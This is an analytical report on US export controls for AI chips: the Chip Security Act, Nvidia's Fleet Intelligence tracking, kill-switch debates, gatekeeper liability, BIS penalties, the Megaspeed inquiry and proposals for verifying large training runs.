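Nvidia has much less business left to lose in China itself. It has told investors to expect no revenue there, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), although it still sold $2.4 billion worth of less advanced chips to the country in its latest quarter, about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue for the period. Some of the buyers that a kill switch would put off are those the export rules are meant to exclude, so losing them does not harm the policy. The serious commercial risk is losing lawful customers elsewhere. Most of them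 have little choice while advanced chips remain scarce, but a kill switch may lead them to change supplier once they have alternatives.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The main proposal in Congress, the Chip Security Act, concerns tracking. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025 with a deadline of 180 days for the first requirements. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a rewritten version in March 2026. That version, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Secretary of Commerce one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country.

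The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the buyer's approved site. The committee's text requires only what is practicable, using techniques that are feasible and appropriate when the law takes effect. A company could cite that limit if Commerce asked for a method that nobody had yet gotten to work.

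Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, lists inspections, company attestations and location signals as ways to comply. Location signals would be the toughest, because a chip would have to report its location when it came online. The Commerce Department would choose among the methods, and one would be enough.

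A company could comply without giving anyone the power to disable its products, because a mechanism that verifies diversion can report it and leave the chip running. An express ban on kill switches in the final law would still matter, because it would stop Commerce from later adding one and calling it a security mechanism.

By early December 2026, the bill was close to passing but was not law. Its supporters had turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The plan to attach three export-control measures to the defence bill was public by July, when Beijing condemned it as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper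 and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first endorsed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal, citing a Bloomberg report, writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills. Congress had not yet released the text of the combined package, which both chambers still had to pass and the president had to sign.

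The wording could therefore still differ from the committee's version. Negotiators had already softened another of the three bills, the MATCH Act, which restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. Inclusion in the package is also uncertain until the text appears. In 2025, Nvidia successfully lobbied, with White House backing, to keep a different chip measure, the Gain AI Act, out of that year's defence bill.

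If the president signs the bill before the end of December 2026 and the one-year deadline stays in it, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement, though it could act sooner.

### Who wants the bill, and who does not

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, backs all three measures. She wants every chip that leaves the United States to carry a tag, so that officials can tell which country it goes to (Faisal quotes her summary). In his opening statement at the December hearing, Scott asked whether companies could be trusted to hold the country's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (reproduced in Hendrix). The alleged replica servers in the Super Micro case strengthened their argument by suggesting that paperwork and warehouse visits were not enough.

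The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia and AMD, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". AMD does not appear to have published its own position on the bill or on kill switches. It may agree with the association, or it may just be content to let Nvidia take the criticism.

Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, gives a different account of Nvidia's view. He said in November 2026 that Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could "of course" do what the bill requires, according to Newsroom America. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the bill's success, so his word alone does not settle the matter. But in 2025 Reuters found independent experts who also said the technology was readily available,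 with much of it already in Nvidia's chips.

The SIA's objection is strongest against a worldwide system of location signals that has to withstand determined smugglers. Nobody has publicly shown that such a system works on hundreds of thousands of chips. The objection hardly applies to audits, which are long-established, and the House committee's text would let Commerce start with them.

Rehman, by contrast, criticises the bill as too slow and too weak. She is not a lawyer and does not present her post as deep research, but her point about inspections is good. The bill calls for "periodic" audits, not random or unannounced ones, so a dishonest operator might have time to prepare. Prosecutors describe this kind of preparation in the Super Micro case. Rehman also assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the SIA, lengthened the deadlines. She offers no direct evidence for this, although the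 SIA did oppose the bill.

### Which objections also apply to location checks

In its post, Nvidia criticizes kill switches, back doors and spyware together. People often use the same arguments against tracking, but only some of them apply.

| Objection | Against remote disabling | Against location checks |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen key could stop many chips at once | Strong against a stop command, weaker against expiring licences | Does not apply if the check only reports |
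| An outage could stop honest customers' chips | Strong against expiring licences | Does not apply if the check only reports |
| Extra code gives attackers another way in | Applies | Applies, with less at stake |
| Foreign buyers will distrust American chips | Strong | Applies, but more weakly |
| The owner loses control of the chip | Strong | The owner gives up information, not control |
| Nobody has proved that it works at scale | Applies | Applies to signals, hardly to audits |

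The argument about a single point of failure is weaker against location checks than against remote disabling, because a failed check need not stop a chip from working. If a landmark server breaks down, a chip in Singapore may be unable to prove that it is there. An inspector might make a wasted trip, but the chip's owner can continue to work. However, if a missed check automatically cancelled an operating licence, a fault in the location system could stop chips, and location checks would carry the same risk as remote disabling.

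A location check could also help attackers. Any program that communicates externally may contain a flaw, and a list of where a country keeps its most powerful chips would interest spies and saboteurs. The check can limit this risk by recording only a country or a large area. Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, collects much more, so it raises more privacy questions than a timed reply alone would.

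The H20 affair supports Nvidia's argument about trust. China's regulator complained of tracking as well as remote shutdown, and a buyer who suspects American chips may not care about the difference between the two. Supporters of location checks can publish the code and let outsiders examine the firmware, which should reassure a careful customer in Seoul or Frankfurt but probably not a government that has already decided to favour Huawei.

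A more serious concern is that tracking could lead to disabling. A chip that can prove its identity and regularly contacts a trusted server already has some of the parts that an expiring licence needs. Chipmakers have reason to worry because Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips, which a system would verify before a chip could connect. But that would need another vote in Congress, as well as firmware that stops a chip from working without a licence, which chipmakers can leave out of a location check.

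### From "no evidence" to a required tool

In May 2025, Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. He said that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tons and would not fit in anyone's pocket. That same month, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed. It is not publicly known whether Huang had heard of the request when he spoke.

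A group of senators later wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Huang's statements had contradicted reporting available at the time and were not "simply wrong in hindsight". They asked the Secretary to suspend Nvidia's export licences for China and for intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that strict compliance was a top priority and that it was working closely with customers and the government.

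Nvidia changed its practice before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, changed his account. Fleet Intelligence was optional when Nvidia announced it in December 2025, but on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use it. Huang sat for an interview with House members the next day. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* reports that he had earlier spoken with certainty, but many of his answers in the interview were that he did not know or could not recall. Two days later, he acknowledged to senators that smuggling was happening but maintained that the company had followed the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

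The timing suggests Nvidia acted under pressure. Prosecutors had brought the Super Micro case, the Megaspeed investigation was public, and Congress was about to decide on the Chip Security Act. A company in that position may adopt its own tool to show a law is unnecessary, or to make sure the law fits the tool it already has. Nvidia has not said whether it had either aim.

Requiring Fleet Intelligence is consistent with Nvidia's opposition to kill switches, because the tool only reads data from a chip. The requirement is harder to reconcile with the 2025 post, which emphasized optional software that the user controls. A neocloud in Malaysia can still refuse to install the tool, but perhaps only by giving up its supply of Nvidia chips. If it installs the tool to keep that supply, its consent is limited in much the same way as that of a chip buyer under a tracking law.

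Nvidia can accept its own requirement while resisting a legal one. It can delay its requirement, change it or make an exception for a large customer. A law would take away that freedom and bring government penalties. It would also cover chips that go to resellers and other buyers that Nvidia may not count as neoclouds. Commerce, not Nvidia, would decide what counts as reliable verification, and it might well reject a system in which the customer assigns each machine to a location.

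Nvidia also has commercial reasons to prefer a law. Its own requirement puts it at a disadvantage if a customer who dislikes monitoring can buy from AMD instead. The Chip Security Act would impose the same duty on every American maker of covered chips. If Commerce accepted Fleet Intelligence as an approved mechanism, Nvidia would have a system in use while some competitors were still building theirs.

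Now that Nvidia has adopted the tool, it can't easily argue that tracking is infeasible or would drive away all foreign buyers, which were some of its best arguments against the bill. It can still object to a particular method, to rules that force hardware redesigns, or to a law that leaves room for disabling later. The House committee's version, which permits software and audits, avoids the most serious of these objections.

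In its 30 November announcement, Nvidia supported legislation to give the new remote-access rules a firm basis in statute. On smuggling, it said only that it looked forward to working with Congress and the administration. Senator Jim Banks told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill to limit chip sales and now said it supported the bill. Neither that exchange nor the announcement commits Nvidia to supporting a legal duty to track its chips.

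## What would make chipmakers reliable enforcers

Nvidia can relax its own tracking requirement whenever it likes, so a government that wants dependable help from chipmakers has to consider what they gain and lose by giving it. One way to change those incentives is what legal scholars call gatekeeper liability, which penalises a company that could have stopped someone else's wrongdoing by withholding its goods or services but did not. In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should penalise people who neither commit the wrong nor gain the most from it. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud.

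### Kraakman's conditions

Kraakman proposed four conditions for making somebody a gatekeeper. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes them and applies them to the internet:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers cannot deter it.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent it.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
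- Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent people, such as the friction between a suspicious gatekeeper and its honest customers.

Chip smuggling is a serious problem, and penalties on smugglers only partly deter it. American prosecutors can threaten smugglers with long prison terms, but many live abroad, and their front companies may have no money to pay a fine.

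The three companies also have too little reason of their own to act. Nvidia and AMD earn as much from a chip that ends up in Shenzhen as from one that stays in Johor. AMD does lose something when grey-market sales undercut its prices, and all three fear bad publicity and political anger. But that fear rises and falls with news coverage. Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds only after Megaspeed had become a scandal.

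Chipmakers and foundries differ in how reliably they can prevent diversion. TSMC comes closest to preventing it reliably, because its refusals are the hardest to get around. AMD's refusals matter least, because a buyer it turns down can try Nvidia, which sells far more AI chips.

Detection is probably cheapest for TSMC too, since it has few customers and handles the dies itself. Nvidia has to find out about its customers' customers, although software such as Fleet Intelligence lowers the cost per chip. AMD would have to spread the cost of a similar system over far fewer chips.

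Kraakman also distinguished the jobs a gatekeeper can do. In Zittrain's simplified account, a whistleblower alerts the authorities, a bouncer turns away people who fail some simple test, and a chaperone knows a client well enough to monitor and influence its behaviour. Export law mostly uses chipmakers as bouncers, which suits a company whose involvement ends with the sale. Nvidia can hardly be a chaperone to a company it has never dealt with. A cloud company is better placed to do that job, and so is TSMC during the months of joint engineering before production.

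Meeting Kraakman's conditions may not be enough. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if, together with penalties on the wrongdoers, it deters misconduct more cheaply than the alternatives. Nobody appears to have published that comparison for AI chips. A dollar Nvidia spends investigating a neocloud may well prevent more smuggling than a dollar BIS spends, since Nvidia already knows the products and the market, but this is a guess.

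An AI server also passes several gatekeepers on its way to a data centre. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, a law review article about securities fraud, describes the lawyers, bankers and accountants on a deal as an interlocking web and criticises earlier scholars for studying each one as if it acted alone. In chip sales too, Nvidia, a server maker and a distributor may all miss a front company if each assumes that one of the others has investigated the buyer.

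### When a forbidden sale pays

Suppose a chipmaker gets an order worth V from a buyer it knows to be forbidden. Its profit margin is m, so the sale earns mV. BIS catches it with probability p and fines it twice the value of the sale. On average, the sale still pays if:

mV > p × 2V

p < m ÷ 2

The fine in this example is the legal maximum for a large sale. BIS's *Penalties* gives the maximum administrative fine as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Twice the value is greater for any sale above about $187,000, which is less than the price of one eight-chip AI server. BIS usually raises the $374,474 figure each year for inflation, but the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 adjustment, according to Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026*.

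The table uses each company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product.

| Company and financial year | Gross margin | The sale pays if the chance of a fine is below |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, year to January 2025 | 75% | 37.5% |
| TSMC, 2024 | 56% | 28% |
| AMD, 2024 | 49% | 24.5% |

Margins have changed since then, but a four-point difference in margin changes the result by only two points. The margins are also averages across everything the companies sell, so the margin on a particular AI chip may be higher or lower.

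The formula overstates the temptation when chips are scarce. If Nvidia could sell the chips to a lawful buyer at the same price, the forbidden sale would earn it nothing extra, and even a small chance of a fine should deter it. If the forbidden buyer offered 10 per cent more, the extra profit would be 0.1V, and the sale would be profitable only if p was below 5 per cent. The temptation therefore grows when demand falls and a chipmaker has stock it cannot otherwise sell.

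Most sellers don't know that a buyer is forbidden, and they have to decide how hard to look. Suppose Nvidia receives a $100 million order and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the buyer is a front. An investigation costing $100,000 would settle the matter. If Nvidia ships without investigating, its expected profit in millions of dollars is:

75 − (0.1 × p × 200) = 75 − 20p

If it investigates, it will lose the order one time in ten:

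(0.9 × 75) − 0.1 = 67.4

Investigating pays for Nvidia only if p is above 38 per cent. Almost the whole cost is the risk of losing the order. If another buyer is waiting for the chips, the only cost is the investigators' $100,000 bill, and investigating pays once p exceeds 0.5 per cent. A government that wants thorough checks should therefore watch chipmakers most closely when demand for chips is weak.

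### What the formula leaves out

Where a rule depends on the seller's knowledge, BIS has to find the chips in China and prove what the seller knew or avoided knowing. If BIS discovered half of all diversions but could prove knowledge in only a fifth of those cases, p would be 10 per cent, well below the break-even point for all three companies.

On the other side of the account, BIS can deny a company its export privileges, and this could cost far more than a fine. Suppose that a temporary ban would cost Nvidia $10 billion in profit. For a forbidden sale worth $1 billion, the break-even chance of being caught would fall to:

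0.75 ÷ (2 + 10) ≈ 6 per cent

But Nvidia might doubt that BIS would go that far. If it expected a ban in only one case out of 20, the average cost of that threat would be $0.5 billion:

0.75 ÷ (2 + 0.5) = 30 per cent

Nvidia has some reason to doubt that the government would impose a ban, because a ban would also hurt American cloud companies that buy its chips for their data centres abroad. The administration has also been friendly to Nvidia's leadership. Mollman and Feldman report that President Trump called Huang twice during his brief absence as chief executive in November 2026. Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials give Nvidia's board assurances about Huang's return.

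Prosecution may deter individuals more than fines deter their employer. The maximum criminal penalty is 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation, according to BIS. A salesperson who approves a bad order earns only a small part of the company's profit on it but personally risks prison. The charges against Super Micro's co-founder, who has pleaded not guilty, show that prosecutors will pursue senior people.

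Reputation also matters, although its effect is hard to quantify. A chipmaker that lost the trust of Congress could face stricter laws for years, which would hurt it more than losing one customer.

### The fines BIS has imposed

In February 2026, Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay a $252.5 million fine for shipping equipment to China through South Korea. The fine was the maximum, twice the value of the shipments. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* calls a maximum fine uncommon, since BIS usually settles for less. The company also had to accept audits and a suspended order denying its export privileges, which BIS could bring into force if the company broke the terms.

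The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reports that BIS also fined Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, $95 million for exports to companies on the Entity List. It also reports that Peters, the bureau's head of export enforcement, says the current maximum fines are too low. If Congress doubled the maximum to four times the value of a sale, the chance of being fined at which an illegal sale breaks even would fall from 37.5 to about 19 per cent, assuming a 75 per cent margin.

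Smaller companies can pay a larger multiple of the goods' value, or nothing. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes a California company that sold about $400,000 worth of brushes to two listed Chinese companies through distributors. BIS set a penalty of $1.7 million for 18 violations, more than four times the value of the goods, but suspended it. The case is relevant to Nvidia because BIS held the manufacturer responsible for sales made through distributors.

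In an older and much larger case, BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023 for selling about $1.1 billion worth of drives to Huawei. The fine was only 27 per cent of the value of the sales, so a company with a higher gross margin than that would keep some gross profit even if it was certain to be caught. However, BIS said the fine was more than twice its estimate of Seagate's net profit on the sales, so whether a fine of this size removes the profit depends on which costs one subtracts.

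The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice claimed in their November statement on Megaspeed that Commerce had raised monetary penalties eighteen-fold over the Biden administration. They gave no figures, and the claim cannot easily refer to total fines. The Seagate fine dates from the Biden years, so eighteen times the total would be at least:

18 × $300 million = $5.4 billion

The fines on Applied Materials, Cadence, Exyte and the brush maker total about $351 million. The departments may have meant the typical fine or compared different periods. Fines have clearly become heavier, but nobody can check the multiple until Commerce publishes its calculation.

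None of these fines were against a designer or maker of AI chips. TSMC's possible fine over the Sophgo dies would be the first real test, and it has been pending since at least April 2025.

Harsher penalties for smugglers could also lead chipmakers to check less. A University of Chicago doctoral thesis by a different Huang distinguishes gatekeepers who must block wrongdoers from those who must report them. Suppose a government imposes harsher sentences on smugglers but spends less on catching them, so that smuggling is as risky as before. Fewer cases then come to light, so a chipmaker that failed to block a smuggler is less likely to be found out and may check less. For gatekeepers who report their suspicions, the thesis finds the effect could go either way. This is a reason to pay for more inspectors before raising the maximum sentence.

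### BIS and the handling of the Megaspeed inquiry

BIS is small compared with the companies it supervises. Congress gave it $191 million for the 2024 financial year, about as much as Nvidia's data-centre business took in every four hours in the quarter to October 2026.

BIS is also giving companies less help in following the rules. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that government training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen. In *Mind the Gap*, Powers (2026) likewise finds that Commerce is stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry. Small resellers, unlike Nvidia, often can't afford lawyers to work out what a new rule means, yet a small reseller may be the last company to deal with a buyer before the chips disappear.

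The Megaspeed case has raised doubts about whether BIS can independently investigate the most important company it regulates. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times report of 9 November 2026 that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS agents on the case in August 2025. Teter reportedly wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official told the Times that Kessler replied that they should handle the case strictly by the book.

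Some officials still thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the case. According to the Times, the Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work, and the case moved to Justice.

A week later, the two departments said in a joint statement that they wanted to correct inaccurate information in the press, but they did not identify the errors. They did not mention Teter's email or a pause, so they neither confirmed nor denied the main points of the Times report.

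In both versions, the Justice Department took over the inquiry. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) labels the email, Kessler's reported permission and the pause as allegations because they come from unnamed officials. The transfer has an ordinary explanation. BIS can impose fines, but only the Justice Department can prosecute, and prosecutors often ask other agencies to wait so that the two inquiries don't interfere.

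It is also normal for a company's lawyer to contact investigators. It is less normal for the lawyer to say that their superior has approved the approach, because staff may feel pressure even if the superior then tells them to follow the rules. There is no public evidence that the email caused the transfer. But no charges had been announced in the case by early December 2026, more than a year later, and Singapore says it received only limited help after asking the United States for it in September 2025.

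Democrats in Congress want to know whether Nvidia's contacts with the Commerce Department influenced the US investigation into suspected diversion of chips to China, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026). The senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees have opened an inquiry into the administration's wider dealings with Nvidia, as Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reports. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

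Warren had already used a statutory power in July 2026 to demand information about the enforcement of AI chip controls, as the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) announced. If BIS had to publish the number of cases it opens, closes and refers to the Justice Department, Congress could learn that a case had stalled without waiting for a scandal.

### Nvidia's new posts and board committee

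Nvidia has responded with the chief compliance officer, vice president of global intelligence and board committee that Huang described to the Senate. Martin reports that it will also set up a team to test the national-security risk of its products, services and customers. These staff can investigate a buyer's owners more deeply than a sales department would, and board members can ask why a manager overruled a warning.

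It is unclear how much power the new officers will have. Huang did not say in his written statement who the chief compliance officer will report to or whether the officer can block a sale. If the officer answers to an executive whose bonus depends on revenue, the incentive to accept doubtful orders remains. Nvidia could reduce that incentive by letting the officer stop any order and allowing only the board committee to reverse the decision.

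Nvidia's chain of responsibility for export compliance also needs attention. According to Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang named Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, as the executive with whom "the buck stops" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*). A general counsel has to defend the company in investigations, which can conflict with finding and admitting the company's own mistakes. Many large banks separate the two posts for this reason.

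A board committee should have its own investigators and hear directly from the compliance staff. Huang told Senator Pete Ricketts that he had not volunteered his relationships to the board, and that directors had not asked him about them until recently. A committee that relies on executives to report problems could miss the next conflict of interest in the same way.

### Stricter liability and safe harbours

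Congress could make a chipmaker pay for diverted chips whether or not it knew about the diversion. BIS would then not have to prove knowledge, and the chipmaker would no longer gain by not asking questions. The chipmaker would also have a reason to choose careful distributors and keep investigating after a sale.

But the easiest way for a chipmaker to limit such liability is to refuse anyone who looks risky. Huang's thesis gives the example of banks that left Caribbean countries to avoid being punished for serving money launderers. Honest people there lost banking services too. Small cloud companies in Southeast Asia could lose access to chips in the same way. Richard Rudometkin, the sales executive at International Computer Concepts, already worries that the new country rules are "vilifying an entire region".

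Strict liability can also push smugglers from one company to another. If Nvidia checks more carefully than AMD, some smugglers will try AMD. AMD will then have to match Nvidia, and both may end up checking more than is useful. The thesis therefore recommends strict liability mainly where duplicate checks are the greater problem, and a duty of reasonable care where competitors push wrongdoers onto each other. For chips, this suggests strict liability for a few things the company controls, such as shipping to an address it never confirmed, and a duty of reasonable care for later resales.

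A safe harbour is a promise of lighter treatment for a company that takes specified precautions. For example, BIS could waive fines for an exporter whose chips all pass regular location checks, unless the exporter knew of a violation. This would give the exporter a reason to install the location-check system and investigate chips that stop responding. The transistor count in the foundry rule already works a little like a safe harbour.

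A safe harbour could lead companies to do only what it requires. A location check doesn't identify the user, so it shouldn't protect a company that ignored signs of a forbidden tenant. Congress would also have to keep the terms up to date, because otherwise an exporter protected under terms set in 2027 would have little reason to adopt a better check in 2030.

### Duties to report and rewards for insiders

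American banks must report suspicious transactions to the government, and chipmakers could have a similar duty. Nvidia would have to tell BIS when it refused a buyer or added one to its "no sell" list. BIS could then warn AMD, the server makers and the distributors, which may not know about the refusal.

Companies required to report everything suspicious may report far too much. American banks file more than four million such reports a year, and BIS could not read even a small fraction of that many. But chipmakers have far fewer customers than banks, and BIS could require them to report only refusals and failed inspections. Lawmakers may also give companies immunity in return for reports, but they find it hard to decide how much, according to the Harvard Law School Forum's article. Companies with too little immunity will keep quiet about suspicions that reflect badly on them, while a company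 with too much could report a buyer and then go on supplying it.

BIS already reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) concludes that prompt disclosure can still earn a meaningful reduction, even in cases involving semiconductors and China. The discount encourages companies to disclose, but it also lowers the penalty they can expect for making a forbidden sale. It therefore works best for mistakes, and BIS should give much less credit to a company whose managers planned the sale.

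Rewards for individual whistleblowers attack the problem from inside the company. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed such a scheme for chip smuggling in 2025, in the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases. On those terms, a tip that led to the maximum fine on the $510 million worth of servers in the Super Micro case could earn at least:

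$510 million × 2 × 10% = $102 million

That would tempt almost any employee or broker and make smugglers wary of each other. But the reward depends on the government collecting the fine. Reporting a front company with no money would earn nothing, so informants would have more reason to report a rich American supplier than the smuggler. BIS might also need to pay a fixed sum from public funds, protect informants who live abroad, and hire people to sort good tips from bad.

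### Outside audits and a register of chips

Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say the company's own auditors counted replicas, which shows why internal auditors may not be enough. Outside auditors don't have colleagues in the company's sales department, but they still want to be rehired. Eckstein and Shapira argue in *Compliance Gatekeepers* that the government should not treat a company leniently for hiring outside experts unless those experts face a real threat of liability, or at least have to be transparent about their work.

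BIS could go further by choosing the auditor and the date of the visit, with the exporter paying for the audit. The auditor would test a random sample of powered-on chips and send the result to BIS and the exporter at the same time. Like BIS's own inspections, these audits would reveal little about who uses the chips and would need the host country's cooperation.

Any of these checks would work better with a register that recorded the owner and declared site of every controlled chip. If a buyer resold 800 chips, both parties would have to report the sale before the register changed. Nvidia could refuse repairs and software support to anyone who wasn't the registered owner. A lender could check whether a borrower owned the chips it offered as collateral.

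A smuggler can still report a false sale to a front company, so the register would be only as reliable as the checks on new owners. Someone would also have to enter chips that are already in use. The government could begin with new chips sold to the five countries that now need a licence, and learn about the practical problems before it tried to register millions of chips.

Senators Marsha Blackburn and Mark Kelly introduced a bill in June 2026 to speed up changes to the Entity List, according to Ripon Advance's *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation's Entity List* (2026). Faster listings would also help close the gap that remains when only Nvidia refuses a buyer. But hurried listings can harm companies that have done nothing wrong, and a front company can re-form under a new name.

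### When the breach lies in the computation

AI safety rules are harder for a chipmaker to enforce because someone can break them using chips that are in the right country and have the right owner. A chip multiplies the same kinds of numbers whether or not its user tested the resulting model for dangerous abilities.

A rule based on the total amount of computing looks easier to check. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An H100 can perform nearly 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second without sparsity. If it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴, and the time needed is:

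10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds ≈ 790 chip-years

Ten thousand H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. Each chip would perform only 10²¹ of them, and a counter on one chip could not show whether those operations went into training one large model or hundreds of small ones. Somebody would have to link the records of all 10,000 chips to find out.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It has four steps:

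1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model in its memory. The fingerprint identifies the model's state at that moment but doesn't reveal its contents.
2. The developer keeps a record of its training runs, including the data, the code and saved copies of the model.
3. Inspectors collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips.
4. The developer shows which declared run each fingerprint came from, and the inspectors repeat short parts of the run to confirm it.

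A developer that secretly trained a large model would probably have some fingerprints it could not explain. But inspectors would need to sample from all the relevant chips, including any the developer had not declared, so the scheme would depend on the same kind of register as export enforcement. The scheme could show how a developer had trained a model, but not whether it had released the model without a required test, unless the test also ran on monitored chips and left a record.

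Other proposals would limit what chips can do. In 2024, researchers at RAND described one called a fixed set, in which a chip can exchange data quickly with a small group of other chips but only slowly with the rest. Owners could still run many smaller jobs, but a training run across thousands of chips would be very slow. New training methods may make this limit less effective. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, from 2023, let groups of chips train a language model together while exchanging about 500 times less data. Fast connections also have lawful uses, so the limit would burden developers who obey safety rules.

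Chipmakers could build some of these features, but they would be poor judges of what the records meant. They fail Kraakman's conditions for AI safety enforcement mainly because detecting breaches would cost them too much. Nvidia would need to understand a customer's models, tests and release plans, which is the work of what Kraakman calls a chaperone. A regulator with access to the developer, or a cloud company following the regulator's instructions, could find a breach more cheaply. Nvidia could then act as what Kraakman calls a bouncer and refuse new chips to a named developer, which is a serious threat to a fast-growing one.

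### The case against giving one supplier this power

Nvidia already has great influence over which companies can build large data centres. If it could also decide who had broken a safety rule, a mistaken or self-interested decision could ruin a developer, who might have no right to see the evidence and nobody to appeal to. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes how American agencies have required large companies to inspect and punish other firms through their contracts. This helps regulators with small budgets, but the article warns that a badly designed system creates "unaccountable authority".

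Nvidia also has money at stake in its customers. Its guarantee for OpenAI's affiliate gives it a reason not to punish OpenAI, and it would lose much less by punishing a developer that was moving to a competitor's chips. Even if Nvidia acted fairly, its customers would have reason to suspect bias, and an antitrust regulator might agree.

Governments could misuse the power as well. An administration that wanted to punish a developer for political reasons might find it easier to pressure Nvidia privately than to bring a case in court. In 2006, Zittrain expected that as regulators lost other points of control, they would ask software authors for programs that could be recalled or changed after users had obtained them, and perhaps for programs that disabled other people's software. Governments would probably make similar requests of a chipmaker that could limit its chips remotely.

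Supporters can reply that somebody has to be able to stop a dangerous training run, and that only a few companies supply the hardware. The law could leave the decision to a public body, which would investigate, publish its reasons and give the developer a chance to appeal. Chipmakers would only carry out the order. In an emergency, the order could take effect at once and lapse after a few days unless a court renewed it. All suppliers would have to obey the same order, so Nvidia could not spare a favoured customer and would not lose a sale to AMD by complying.

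Even this arrangement would have little effect on Google, which trains its Gemini models on chips of its own design. TSMC makes those chips and could hold back the next batch, but it knows even less than Nvidia about what its customers compute.
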